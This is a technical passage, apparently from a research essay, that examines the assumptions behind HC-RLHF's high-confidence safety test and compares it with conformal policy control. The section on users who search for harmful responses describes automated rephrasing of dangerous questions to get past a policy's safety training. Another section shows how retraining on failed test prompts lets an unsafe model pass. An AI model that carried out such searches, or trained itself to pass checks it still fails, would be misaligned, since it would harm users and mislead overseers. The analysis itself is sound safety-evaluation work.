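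The proof assumes that the cost model is a fixed function, so that independent prompts give independent costs. If the model's training data included comparisons on the test prompts, it may score responses to those prompts differently from responses to new ones. The error could go either way, but it is more likely to make the policy look too safe. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes apart the scores of the two responses in each comparison. On a prompt from its training data, the cost model may therefore assign too low a cost to responses like the less harmful one, and a policy trained to avoid harm mostly writes responses of that kind.

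Suppose the overlap lowers the average cost on the test prompts by 0.2. This bias is small, since annotators comparing two responses whose costs differ by 0.2 would split about 55 to 45. With the earlier illustrative numbers (4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1), a policy whose true average is 0.1 over the limit would pass 49 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent. With 16,000 prompts, it would pass 89 per cent of the time, because a larger test reduces the margin without reducing the bias.

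The policy's training prompts and the test prompts can also overlap by accident. Preference datasets often contain several comparisons for the same prompt, and a developer who splits the rows at random will put many prompts in both sets. With 72,000 training rows and 4,000 test rows, a test prompt that appears in just one other row has a 95 per cent chance of also being in the training set.

A developer can fix this by grouping the rows by prompt, merging near-duplicates and setting the test prompts aside before fitting the cost model or training the policy. A developer who already has a cost model and isn't sure what data it was fitted on can collect new test prompts from the same source. The new prompts don't need human labels, so collecting them takes much less work than fitting the cost model again.

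The pretraining data of the base models in HC-RLHF's experiments is harder to check. It may include some prompts from BeaverTails, which has been public since 2023. This is probably a smaller problem, since training a model only to predict the text of a dangerous question does not teach it to refuse the question.

### Independence between prompts

The proof also assumes that the test prompts are independent of one another. Safety datasets often violate this assumption. An author may write ten versions of a question about picking locks, a developer may fill one template with the names of different drugs, and prompts from a single user's session tend to share a topic. If the policy gives a harmful response to one version of a question, it will probably give one to the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

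For groups of k prompts whose costs have correlation ρ, the variance of the sample average is

(σ² / m) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the costs and m the number of prompts. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is 3.7. The 4,000 prompts are then worth about 1,080 independent ones, and the margin should be √3.7, or 1.9, times as large. The last column below gives the chance that a policy barely over the limit passes if the developer ignores the groups and uses the ordinary margin of 0.10.

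| Prompts per group | Correlation | Equivalent independent prompts | Correct margin | Chance of wrongly passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4,000 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3,080 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2,110 | 0.14 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1,080 | 0.19 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 255 | 0.40 | 37% |

Policies further over the limit also pass more often when prompts are correlated. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, a policy 0.1 over the limit passes about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for independent prompts.

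A developer who knows the groups can estimate the correct margin from the test costs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses a correction called the clustered standard error. For each pair of prompts in the same group, counted in both orders, it multiplies the two costs' differences from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by m² and adds the result to the usual variance of the sample average. Costs in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average, so most of the products are positive and the margin grows. If all groups have the same size, there are m(k − 1) products. Each is ρσ² on average, which gives the factor in the formula above.

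The correction needs many groups. In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that explicitly modeled the groups contained it often enough. A developer with 4,000 prompts from 20 templates has only 20 groups, so the sample is small in this sense.

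For groups of equal size, the developer can get nearly the same answer by treating each group's average cost as one observation, as with repeated responses to the same prompt. With 400 groups of 10, this gives the correct margin of 0.19. Keeping only one prompt from each group is also valid, but the margin would be 0.32.

It is better to avoid dependence between prompts when collecting them. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* (2018), a paper on comparing algorithms experimentally, points out that experimenters can guarantee independence by design. For the safety test, this could mean taking each prompt from a different user and using each template only once.

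Switching to another upper confidence bound does not help, because all the bounds described earlier also assume independence. For example, with the exact bound for yes-or-no labels, 230 prompts without a harmful response certify a limit of 1 per cent only if the prompts are independent. If they instead come from 23 templates, and the policy's responses to prompts from the same template are either all harmful or all harmless, there are only 23 independent observations, which support a limit of only 9.5 per cent.

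### Normal averages

HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that the individual cost estimates are normally distributed. Elsewhere, Chittepu and colleagues claim only that the average of these estimates is approximately normal, by the central limit theorem.

*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a paper about statistical tests in information retrieval research, explains that the t-test's normality assumption concerns the sample mean. By a theorem of Cramér's, the mean is exactly normal only if the individual scores are, and real scores almost never are. The safety guarantee's assumption that the average cost is normal is therefore false for practically any cost model, so the useful question is how far the average is from normal.

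With 4,000 prompts, the normal approximation is usually close. The main source of error is skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a normal distribution and positive when a few costs are much higher than the rest. By a standard correction to the approximation, each unit of skewness raises the failure probability of a 10 per cent test by about 0.2 percentage points at this sample size. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly lopsided and has a skewness of 2, the failure probability would be about 10.4 per cent with 4,000 prompts and about 12.5 per cent with 100.

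Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language-model evaluations with right-or-wrong answers. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3 to 100 questions each and checked how often intervals from different methods contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. The results were worse with fewer questions.

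They accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but decline to name a sample size that is always large enough. That caution matters for safety tests because a policy trained to avoid harm may fail only once in 10,000 questions. Very few of the models in their main simulations failed that rarely, since every accuracy between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely.

### A rare cost that the test misses

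Suppose that a policy's responses have a cost of −1 with probability 0.9999 and a cost of 20,000 otherwise. The true average is

0.9999 × (−1) + 0.0001 × 20,000 ≈ 1

so the policy is over a limit of 0. The chance that 4,000 independent prompts produce no response with the high cost is 0.9999 to the power of 4,000, or 67 per cent. In that case every cost in the sample is −1, the sample standard deviation is 0, the Student's t bound is −1, and the policy passes. If even one response has the high cost, the sample average jumps to about 4 and the policy fails. The test therefore passes an unsafe policy 67 per cent of the time, although it promises at most 10 per cent.

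The test margin gives no protection because it comes from the same sample, and when the sample lacks the rare cost, both its average and its standard deviation are too low. The problem remains in a more realistic example. If the ordinary costs varied around −1 with a standard deviation of 5, the upper confidence bound would be about −0.9 in most samples without the rare cost, and nothing in those samples would look unusual.

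No sample size makes the t-test safe for every distribution. However many prompts a developer uses, we can construct a policy whose high cost is rarer and larger. *On the T-test* (Novak, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. Even among bounded distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, no sample size keeps the error of the normal and Student's t approximations small for all of them. Novak concludes that nobody should recommend the t-test in its present form.

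Hoeffding's bound remains valid here, but it is useless. The costs have a range of 20,001, so the margin with 4,000 prompts is about 339. It would reject the unsafe policy, and it would also reject a perfectly safe policy whose cost was always −1. To pass that safe policy at a limit of 0, a developer would need a very large test:

| Bound | Prompts needed to pass a policy whose cost is always −1 |
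|---|---|
| Betting, largest safe constant stake | 46,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 140,000 |
| Hoeffding | 460 million |

Any valid test would need at least about 46,000 prompts. If a cost of 20,000 occurred just over once in 20,001 responses, the average cost would be above 0, but a sample of fewer than about 46,000 prompts would have more than a 10 per cent chance of missing every such response. So the betting bound is as good as possible in this example, and the remaining difficulty is a lack of data.

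The example is deliberately extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 10 already means that annotators would agree on the more harmful response more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so there is no reason for a cost model to produce scores in the thousands. With a realistic range, missing a high-cost kind of response affects the average far less. If a sample of 4,000 prompts has more than a 10 per cent chance of missing a kind of response, that kind must make up less than 0.058 per cent of responses. If costs span 40 points, it can add at most 0.023 to the average, which is less than a quarter of the test margin. With 200 prompts, the limit is 0.46.

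The normal approximation is probably adequate for HC-RLHF's 4,000 prompts as long as the cost model's scores stay within a few tens of points. Novak's advice is too strict for that case but sound for a small test or for scores with no known upper limit.

Looking at the sample is not a reliable way to check the approximation. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* suggests drawing many new samples with replacement from the observed costs and plotting their averages against a normal distribution. This can reveal strong skewness in those costs. But if the original sample contains no response with the rare cost, none of the new samples will either.

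A developer who suspects where the rare harm occurs can search for it more efficiently. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts concern explosives, and the policy gives a disastrous response to 1 per cent of those. A random sample of 4,000 prompts contains about 40 on explosives and misses the problem 67 per cent of the time. If the developer instead draws 2,000 of the 4,000 from this category, they should find about 20 disastrous responses. They must then give the costs of all 2,000 responses a low weight, so that the category still counts for 1 per cent of the average.

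### Quasi-Seldonian guarantees

HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on the normal approximation. Thomas and colleagues allowed approximate bounds because bounds that hold for any distribution tend to be so conservative that some problems would require an impractical amount of data. They add that approximate bounds are common even in high-risk medical research. Besides Student's t, they mention the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

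The bootstrap is not a good alternative for small tests, though, because its intervals were also too narrow in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. For yes-or-no outcomes, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. Neither of these simple methods applies directly to average costs.

Thomas and colleagues recognise that a user may not know which false assumptions a quasi-Seldonian algorithm makes. They ask designers to state the assumptions clearly and to ensure that, for most problems, the failure probability is at most approximately δ. Chittepu and colleagues state the normality assumption next to their theorem but omit it from their abstract, where they claim to prove that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe solution with probability no greater than the user's threshold.

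Even a fully Seldonian version with a betting bound would still need independent and representative prompts.

### Prompts that change after the test

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a stationary prompt distribution, meaning that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the prompts in D. They note that this assumption could fail if, for example, harmful prompts that were rare during training become more common, or users rephrase their prompts to evade detection. They leave both problems to future work.

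The assumption can fail as soon as the model is deployed, because HC-RLHF's prompts come from a research dataset and a company's customers will ask different questions. Their prompts may well be milder on average, but the guarantee still does not cover them.

If costs lie between a and b, replacing one prompt with another can change the cost of the response by at most b − a. Replacing a fraction ε of all prompts therefore changes the average cost by at most

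ε · (b − a)

With a cost range of 40, changing 1 per cent of the prompts could raise the average cost by up to 0.4, four times the test margin of 0.10. The worst case occurs when the most harmful possible responses replace the mildest. If responses to the replaced prompts had an average cost of −3 and responses to the new ones averaged 7, the overall average would rise by 0.1, equal to the whole margin.

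More test prompts don't help, because ε(b − a) doesn't depend on m. A developer can instead test against a lower threshold, τ − ε(b − a). If the policy passes, the original guarantee covers every change that affects at most a fraction ε of the prompts. To allow for a change in 1 per cent of the prompts when the cost has a range of 40, the test would have to use τ − 0.4, and a candidate's expected cost would need to be about 0.7 below τ for it to pass 99 per cent of the time.

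HC-RLHF's heavy constraint tightening therefore has a benefit that the earlier comparison of slack and helpfulness left out. A policy 2.5 to 4.8 points below τ could still meet the limit after a worst-case change in 6 to 12 per cent of prompts. But the standard test checks only whether the policy is below τ, so the user has no guarantee of that margin unless the test uses the lower threshold.

Fairness researchers have studied the same problem in more detail. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) provides a general framework for bounding how much a guarantee of fairness between groups can deteriorate when the data change by a limited amount. In one of its examples, which uses census-style data from US states, a classifier trained on 2014 data to predict income can become less accurate and less fair when applied to 2018 data.

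### Guarantees for a specified shift

The bound of ε · (b − a) is pessimistic because it allows for any change. A user who can describe the likely change more precisely can get a better guarantee. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Seldonian algorithms, called Shifty, for changes in the make-up of a population. Metevier, Niekum and Thomas worked on both Shifty and HC-RLHF.

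The user of a Shifty algorithm first names an attribute that divides the population into groups, such as age bracket. The method assumes that the shares of the groups may change but that the data within each group keep the same distribution. If the user knows the new shares, the algorithm multiplies each observation by a weight,

w = new share of its group / old share of its group

and computes the upper confidence bound from the weighted values. If the user knows only a range for each share, the algorithm looks for the combination of shares that gives the highest bound, and returns a solution only if even that bound is within the limit.

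The same method could work for average cost. Suppose 10 per cent of the 4,000 test prompts are about dangerous topics and have an average cost of 5, while the rest have an average of −3. The standard deviation within each group is 5, and τ is 0. The Student's t bound at δ = 0.1 would then be as follows:

| Share of dangerous prompts in deployment | Weighted average cost | Test margin | Upper confidence bound |
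|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | −2.2 | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 0.13 | −1.3 |
| 30% | −0.6 | 0.16 | −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

A user who expects the share of dangerous prompts to be between 5 and 30 per cent could accept this policy, because the bound is below 0 throughout that range, but a user who thinks the share could reach 40 per cent could not. The margin grows with the shift because a few hundred dangerous prompts then represent a larger part of the future traffic.

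Checking a range of shares doesn't require a smaller δ. The policy passes only if the bound is within the limit for every share in the range, including the correct one. The test can pass an unsafe policy only if the bound at the correct share is below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

The replication study *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues) summarises the original claim as high-confidence fairness without any loss of performance, given enough training data. In a related approach, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable when the mix of protected groups changes. It measures unfairness by a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a quantity per unit of change in its input. Its guarantees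 cover a range of possible populations at once, so the user doesn't need to know which one the predictor will be used on.

A Shifty version of HC-RLHF would handle only one of the two examples that Chittepu and colleagues give. If harmful prompts become more common, the groups' shares change, and the weights account for that. But if users rephrase dangerous questions in new ways, the prompts within the dangerous group change, which the method assumes doesn't happen. The developer would also need a reliable way to sort prompts into groups, both in the test data and in deployment.

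### Users who search for harmful responses

The test assumes that prompts are chosen independently of the policy. Some users violate this assumption by deliberately looking for prompts that get past the finished policy's training, choosing them based on its earlier outputs.

Suppose a user tries different wordings of a dangerous question, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the user has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries, and a computer program can make that many quickly. A successful wording can then spread to other users. If it grows to 1 per cent of traffic and its responses score 20 points higher on cost than the ones they replace, the policy's average cost rises by 0.2, which is twice the test margin. Every response to that wording may be harmful even if the average over all users is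 still within the limit.

A developer can run a known attack method against the finished policy and include the resulting prompts in the test. Each prompt should come from a separate run of the attack, so that the observations are independent. The guarantee then covers that method at the proportion in which it appears in the test. No sample collected beforehand can cover a method invented later. Retesting on recent traffic would detect a new method after it had started to raise the average cost, although each further test needs its own share of δ.

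### Sampling settings

A policy's probabilities depend on the network's weights and on the temperature, a setting developers choose to control how random the responses are. Before the model picks each word or word fragment, the software divides the logarithms of the probabilities by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely choices more likely.

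Changing the sampling temperature after the test changes the policy, even if the weights and prompts stay the same. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the first word of the response to a dangerous question begins a refusal with probability 99.9 per cent and a harmful answer with probability 0.1 per cent. The probability of the harmful answer rises to 1 per cent at a temperature of 1.5 and to 3.1 per cent at 2. If the harmful answer costs 20 points more than the refusal, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 adds about 0.18 to the average cost of responses to such questions.

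Lowering the temperature can make a model less safe. If the most likely response to a prompt is harmful and has a probability of 60 per cent, always choosing the most likely response raises that probability to 100 per cent. Changing the system prompt or compressing the model's weights can also alter the probabilities of its responses.

The developer should therefore run the test with the settings that users will have. If users can choose among several settings, the developer can test each one separately and divide δ among the tests. The developer can also draw a setting at random for each test prompt, in the proportions expected in deployment. This requires no extra prompts, but the guarantee covers only the average over all settings, so one of them could be well over the limit.

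### Long conversations

HC-RLHF treats one prompt and one response as a complete interaction. Chittepu and colleagues note that RLHF for language models traditionally uses this single-step formulation. Their training method also treats a whole response as a single action. In a conversation, however, each new prompt includes the earlier exchanges, so the policy's responses affect the prompts it receives next.

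Suppose a policy's first response has an average cost of −3, and the average rises by 0.2 with each further exchange as users ask follow-up questions. A test on opening prompts would measure an average of −3 and pass the policy easily at τ = 0. But the average would reach 0 at the sixteenth response and exceed it from the seventeenth on.

Adding conversations from an existing dataset to the test prompts only partly solves the problem, because the previous responses were written by another model or an earlier version of the one being tested. The conversations might have gone differently with the policy being tested.

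To cover conversations properly, the developer could treat each one as a single test observation. A person or another language model would play the user, the policy would write all the responses, and the conversation's cost would be the average cost of its responses, or the highest if the developer wants to limit the worst one. Since responses in the same conversation are correlated, 400 conversations of ten exchanges count as 400 observations, not 4,000. The stationarity assumption would then also require the simulated user to react to this policy as real users would.

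## Testing more than one candidate

HC-RLHF's theorem covers one candidate and one safety test, but a developer who gets No Solution Found will often change a setting, train again and rerun the test. Chittepu and colleagues account for repeated comparisons only during training, by tightening the constraint.

### How retries add up

With δ = 0.1, a candidate barely over the limit has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If a developer tests ten such candidates, each on its own set of prompts, the chance that at least one passes is

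1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A developer who produces only unsafe candidates but keeps testing new ones until one passes will almost certainly return an unsafe model, after ten attempts on average.

Using the same 4,000 prompts for all ten tests lowers this probability, because similar policies tend to get low cost estimates on the same samples. If the errors in the candidates' sample averages have a correlation of 0.5, at least one candidate passes about 40 per cent of the time. The candidates' distance from the limit has an even larger effect. In the standard example (4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5), if ten candidates are each 0.1 over the limit, at least one wrongly passes only about 5 per cent of the time. Retries are therefore most dangerous when the training target is the limit itself, as in Safe RLHF.

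### Learning from a failed test

The developer may also reuse the test prompts and design each new candidate after seeing earlier results. Each new candidate then depends on those prompts, so the proof no longer covers even a single test of it.

For example, a candidate might have a true average cost 0.5 above the limit. After it fails the test, the developer reads the 140 most harmful responses and trains the model to refuse those prompts, which lowers the cost of each of those responses by 20 points. The average on the test prompts falls by 140 × 20 / 4,000 = 0.7, to about 0.2 below the limit, and the candidate now passes about nine times in ten. If the training doesn't generalize to other prompts, the model's true average is still about 0.5 above the limit.

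How much repeated testing weakens the guarantee depends on how much the developer learns from each test. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, then before each new attempt they know only that all the earlier ones failed. They could therefore have written down the whole series of training recipes beforehand, so ten tests involve only ten possible candidates.

If the developer instead sees the upper confidence bound, even rounded to one of 20 values, the second candidate could take 20 forms, the third 400, and so on, for a total of about 540 billion possible candidates over ten rounds. Correcting for all of them would require a test margin of about 0.57, even if the normal approximation held for such tiny probabilities.

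### Procedures for several candidates

The developer can often avoid a second test by comparing the candidates on a separate set of validation prompts and testing only the best one. That test can use the full δ, because the guarantee holds regardless of how the developer chose the candidate.

If the developer wants to test several candidates, the simplest correction is to divide δ among them:

1. Fix the number of tests, k, before the first one.
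2. Run each test with a failure probability of δ/k.
3. Return a candidate that passes, or No Solution Found if none does.

Dividing δ equally among the tests is called the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the overall chance of failure at or below δ, whether or not the tests are independent. With ten tests, each uses 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the margin in the standard example grows from 0.10 to 0.18. With 100 tests, it would be 0.24. A candidate has to be 0.29 below the threshold to pass 90 per cent of the time with ten tests, compared with 0.20 for a single test. This increase is small compared with HC-RLHF's tightening of 2.5 to 4.8.

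A developer who doesn't know how many attempts they will need can use δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ. The margin is 0.13 for the first test and 0.29 for the tenth.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses corrections of this kind to choose settings for a trained model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is within the limit. The user can therefore pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data. Similarly, a developer who chooses ten language model policies in advance can test them all and return the most helpful one that passes.

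*Learn then Test* also includes a procedure that doesn't divide δ at all, known as fixed sequence testing:

1. Before seeing any test results, put the candidates in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe.
2. Test the first candidate with the full δ.
3. If it passes, test the next one with the full δ, on the same prompts.
4. Stop at the first failure and return one of the candidates that passed.

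This procedure works because only the first unsafe candidate in the order matters, as *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains. The developer can reach a later unsafe candidate only if the first one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. By contrast, a developer who retrains after each failure continues at the point where this procedure would stop.

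A developer using HC-RLHF could apply this by training six policies with progressively looser limits. Suppose the policies' true average costs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 below the threshold. The developer would reach the fourth policy and pass it about 89 per cent of the time. If they divided δ by six instead, that policy would pass only 66 per cent of the time.

If the developer tests candidates in a fixed order, one early failure ends the search. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points in the order and divide δ among them. They also describe a more flexible scheme in which the developer reassigns a candidate's share of δ to others once it passes. For example, if two candidates start with 0.05 each and one passes, the developer can test the other at 0.10.

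Some problems have a natural order for testing candidates. In HyPAC, for example, Zeng and colleagues show that raising either threshold never reduces the error rate. A looser training limit should usually raise a language model's average cost, but training is noisy, so the order may be wrong. A wrong order doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes testing more likely to stop early.

If the developer collects fresh test prompts for each attempt, they can study every response from a failed test, and even add the old test prompts to the training data, without invalidating the next test. But the chances of a wrong pass still add up, so the developer also has to divide δ among the attempts. Ten attempts with 4,000 prompts each would require 40,000 prompts. If the developer had only 4,000 and split them into ten sets of 400, the margin at δ = 0.01 would be 0.58.

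| Procedure for ten candidates | Test margin | Test prompts | What the developer may use between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one on validation prompts, then test it | 0.10 | 4,000 | Only one test |
| Divide δ, reuse the prompts, stop at the first pass | 0.18 | 4,000 | Pass or fail |
| Fixed order, reuse the prompts, stop at the first failure | 0.10 | 4,000 | Pass or fail |
| Divide δ, fresh prompts each time | 0.18 | 40,000 | All earlier results |

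### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is another way to choose among many settings with one set of data, but its guarantee is about an average over many runs. The user gives each outcome a loss between 0 and B and chooses α, the highest acceptable expected loss. The system has a setting λ, and higher values are safer. From n calibration examples, the method picks the lowest λ for which

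(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here L_i(λ) is the loss on example i, and B stands in for the unknown loss on the next prompt. If all the prompts come independently from the same source, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss over both the next prompt and the randomly drawn calibration data is then at most α.

This requires a much smaller margin than an upper confidence bound. With 4,000 prompts, costs between −20 and 20 and a threshold of 0, the sample average only has to be 0.005 below the threshold, compared with 0.10 for HC-RLHF's test. But if λ can be set finely enough to put the sample average right at that 0.005 margin, the true average will exceed the threshold in nearly half of all calibration draws.

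The method also assumes that raising λ never increases any loss, which often isn't true. Suppose a medical answer contains three claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first is false. The system removes claims that score below λ, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. The loss is a third when λ is 0.65, a half when λ is 0.75, and one when λ is 0.85, because only the false claim is left.

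*Conformal Policy Control* extends the method to losses like this one. The search starts at the safest setting and moves towards riskier ones, stopping as soon as the adjusted average exceeds α. The researchers tested this on 4,851 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered the questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had judged each claim against a reference answer. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. The researchers split the questions at random 25 times, each time using 70 per cent to choose among 200 cutoffs and the rest to check the result. They did this for 20 limits between 0.5 and 10 per cent.

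The average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit at all 20 levels. The method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, and often many more. That advantage comes partly from its weaker guarantee, since Learn then Test's guarantee has to hold with high probability for the calibration data actually drawn. The results are encouraging, but the theorem behind the new method doesn't strictly cover them, because it requires the loss to change smoothly with the cutoff and the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim is removed.

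### Limiting how far a new policy can move

The question-answering experiment only filtered finished answers. The main method in *Conformal Policy Control*, CPC for short, changes the probabilities of whole responses. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss the developer already knows is at most α, and an optimised policy π₁, which may be unsafe. The developer limits how many times more likely a response can become, using a cap β on the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀:

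π_β(y | x) ∝ min( π₁(y | x), β · π₀(y | x) )

The symbol ∝ means the developer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high one gives the optimised policy. The table shows an example for a prompt with three possible responses.

| Cap β | Cautious answer | Full answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
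| 3 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 56.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 (optimised policy) | 30% | 50% | 20% |

If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, a user who accepts α = 5 per cent would want a cap of 3. In practice the developer doesn't know which responses are harmful until someone labels them, and has to choose the cap from calibration data:

1. Collect responses from the safe policy and record the loss ℓ of each one.
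2. Start with a low cap and give each response the weight w = π_β / π₀, which is how much more likely it would be under the capped policy.
3. Compute the weighted average loss, including an imaginary extra response with the largest possible weight and loss.
4. Raise the cap step by step, and keep the last value before this average exceeds α.

The condition in the third and fourth steps is

(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

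The developer can therefore estimate the optimised policy's risk without deploying it. The developer can calculate the weights because it can compute the probability of any response under both policies.

Suppose every prompt is like the one in the table, and the developer has 1,000 calibration responses, of which 10 are harmful and 900 are cautious. The procedure then sets a cap of about 2.5, and the true rate of harmful responses is 4.6 per cent. If the sample had happened to contain only 7 harmful responses, the cap would have been 5.1 and the true rate 6.3 per cent. With 13, the cap would have been 1.7 and the true rate 3.6 per cent.

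The true rate averages almost exactly 5 per cent across all such samples, as the guarantee is meant to ensure. But it exceeds 5 per cent in slightly under half of them and 7 per cent in about one in eight. A developer who wants 90 per cent confidence about their own sample could replace the observed rate of 10 harmful responses in 1,000 with its exact upper confidence bound, 1.54 per cent. This lowers the cap to about 1.4 and reduces the share of full answers from 41 to 29 per cent.

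The formal guarantee for CPC has an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration response is swapped for another. If α is 5 per cent, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 5.95 per cent. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are too hard to compute once the calibration data comes from several updated policies, so the researchers approximate them by treating all past responses as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample. The guarantee for the method as they run it is therefore approximate, much like HC-RLHF's.

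### Rejection sampling

To use the capped policy, the developer draws a response from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β · π₀(y | x) / π₁(y | x) )

If the developer rejects a draft, they draw another. With a cap of 2.5 in the example, they accept every cautious answer, 45 per cent of full answers and 12.5 per cent of harmful ones. Overall they accept 55 per cent of drafts, so each response takes about 1.8 drafts. They could instead draw from the safe policy, but that would take about 4.5 drafts per response in this example.

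Long responses are harder, because the likelihood ratio of a response is the product of the ratios for its words or word fragments. If the optimised policy makes each of 300 fragments 5 per cent more likely, it makes the whole response about 2 million times more likely. A modest cap on the ratio would remove nearly all of that increase.

The choice of safe policy matters for the same reason. A policy that refuses everything is easy to find, but it assigns almost no probability to useful answers, and a low cap keeps those answers rare. CPC is therefore most useful to a developer who already has an acceptable model and wants to improve it.

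The researchers tested the cap itself on other kinds of task. In one, a stand-in for designing biological molecules, a language model with 14 million weights proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were invalid because they broke fixed rules. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80 per cent. The cap controlled this share, and limits above 60 per cent even led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another task, an algorithm chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, and the cap kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20 per cent target. These results support the method, but they don't show how it performs on long chatbot responses with rare harms.

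*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control without likelihood ratios. Its system has a primary model, which might be trained for helpfulness, and a more conservative guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. Calibration data determine the threshold for passing a case to the guardian.

### Comparing the two promises

CPC needs no correction for trying many caps, because its guarantee already accounts for the search. But the selection problem returns if a developer calibrates ten optimised policies on the same data and keeps the one that looks best.

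| | HC-RLHF | CPC |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | At most a δ chance of returning a policy whose average cost is above τ | Expected loss at most α, plus a stability term, averaged over calibration draws |
| A single unlucky draw | Has probability at most δ, but the excess can be any size | Can exceed α often, if other draws make up for it |
| Prompts | Independent, unused in training, and from the same source as users' prompts | The same |
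| Other assumptions | Normally distributed sample average | Safe starting policy, known maximum loss, computable probabilities, stable cap |
| Fallback | No Solution Found | The safe policy |
| Cost at use | None beyond running the model | Two models and often several drafts per response |
| Changing the limit | Usually new training and a new test | New calibration, no new training |

A user can convert either guarantee into the other, but the resulting guarantee is much weaker. If the expected loss is at most 0.5 per cent across calibration draws, the chance of a draw with a true average loss of 5 per cent or more is at most 10 per cent, since otherwise the expected loss would exceed 0.5 per cent. So a user who wants HC-RLHF's kind of guarantee at 5 per cent could set α to 0.5 per cent. In the other direction, a 90 per cent chance of staying within 5 per cent limits the expected loss only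 to 14.5 per cent, because the remaining 10 per cent of runs could have a loss of 100 per cent.

HC-RLHF's guarantee suits a company that trains one model and deploys it for a year, because the company draws data only once and has no later draws to make up for a bad one. For a system that recalibrates every week on new data, a guarantee that holds on average over draws is more meaningful. A developer could also combine the methods by using a policy that has passed HC-RLHF's test as CPC's safe starting point. If both methods use the same bounded score and limit, CPC's first assumption fails only if HC-RLHF has returned an unsafe model, which happens with probability at most δ.

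## What the cost score measures

HC-RLHF's safety test bounds the average score from the cost model, which is a trained network and can be wrong. More test data makes the estimate of that average more precise, but it doesn't make the score a more accurate measure of harm.

### Comparisons leave the zero open

HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. If y₁ is the more harmful one, the loss is

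−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂))

We can add any function of the prompt, h(x), to both costs without changing the difference:

[c(x, y₁) + h(x)] − [c(x, y₂) + h(x)] = c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)

Two cost models can therefore fit every comparison equally well, even though the same policy passes the test under one and fails under the other. In the table below, model B adds 3 to every cost from model A. The test uses 4,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, and the candidate's costs have a standard deviation of 5.

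| | Cost model A | Cost model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the more harmful response in a pair | 0 | 3 |
| Cost of the less harmful response | −4 | −1 |
| Loss on this comparison | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Candidate's average cost | −2 | 1 |
| Upper confidence bound | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Verdict | Return the candidate | No Solution Found |

Each verdict is correct for its own cost model, so neither is a statistical error. The comparisons give no reason to prefer one model to the other.

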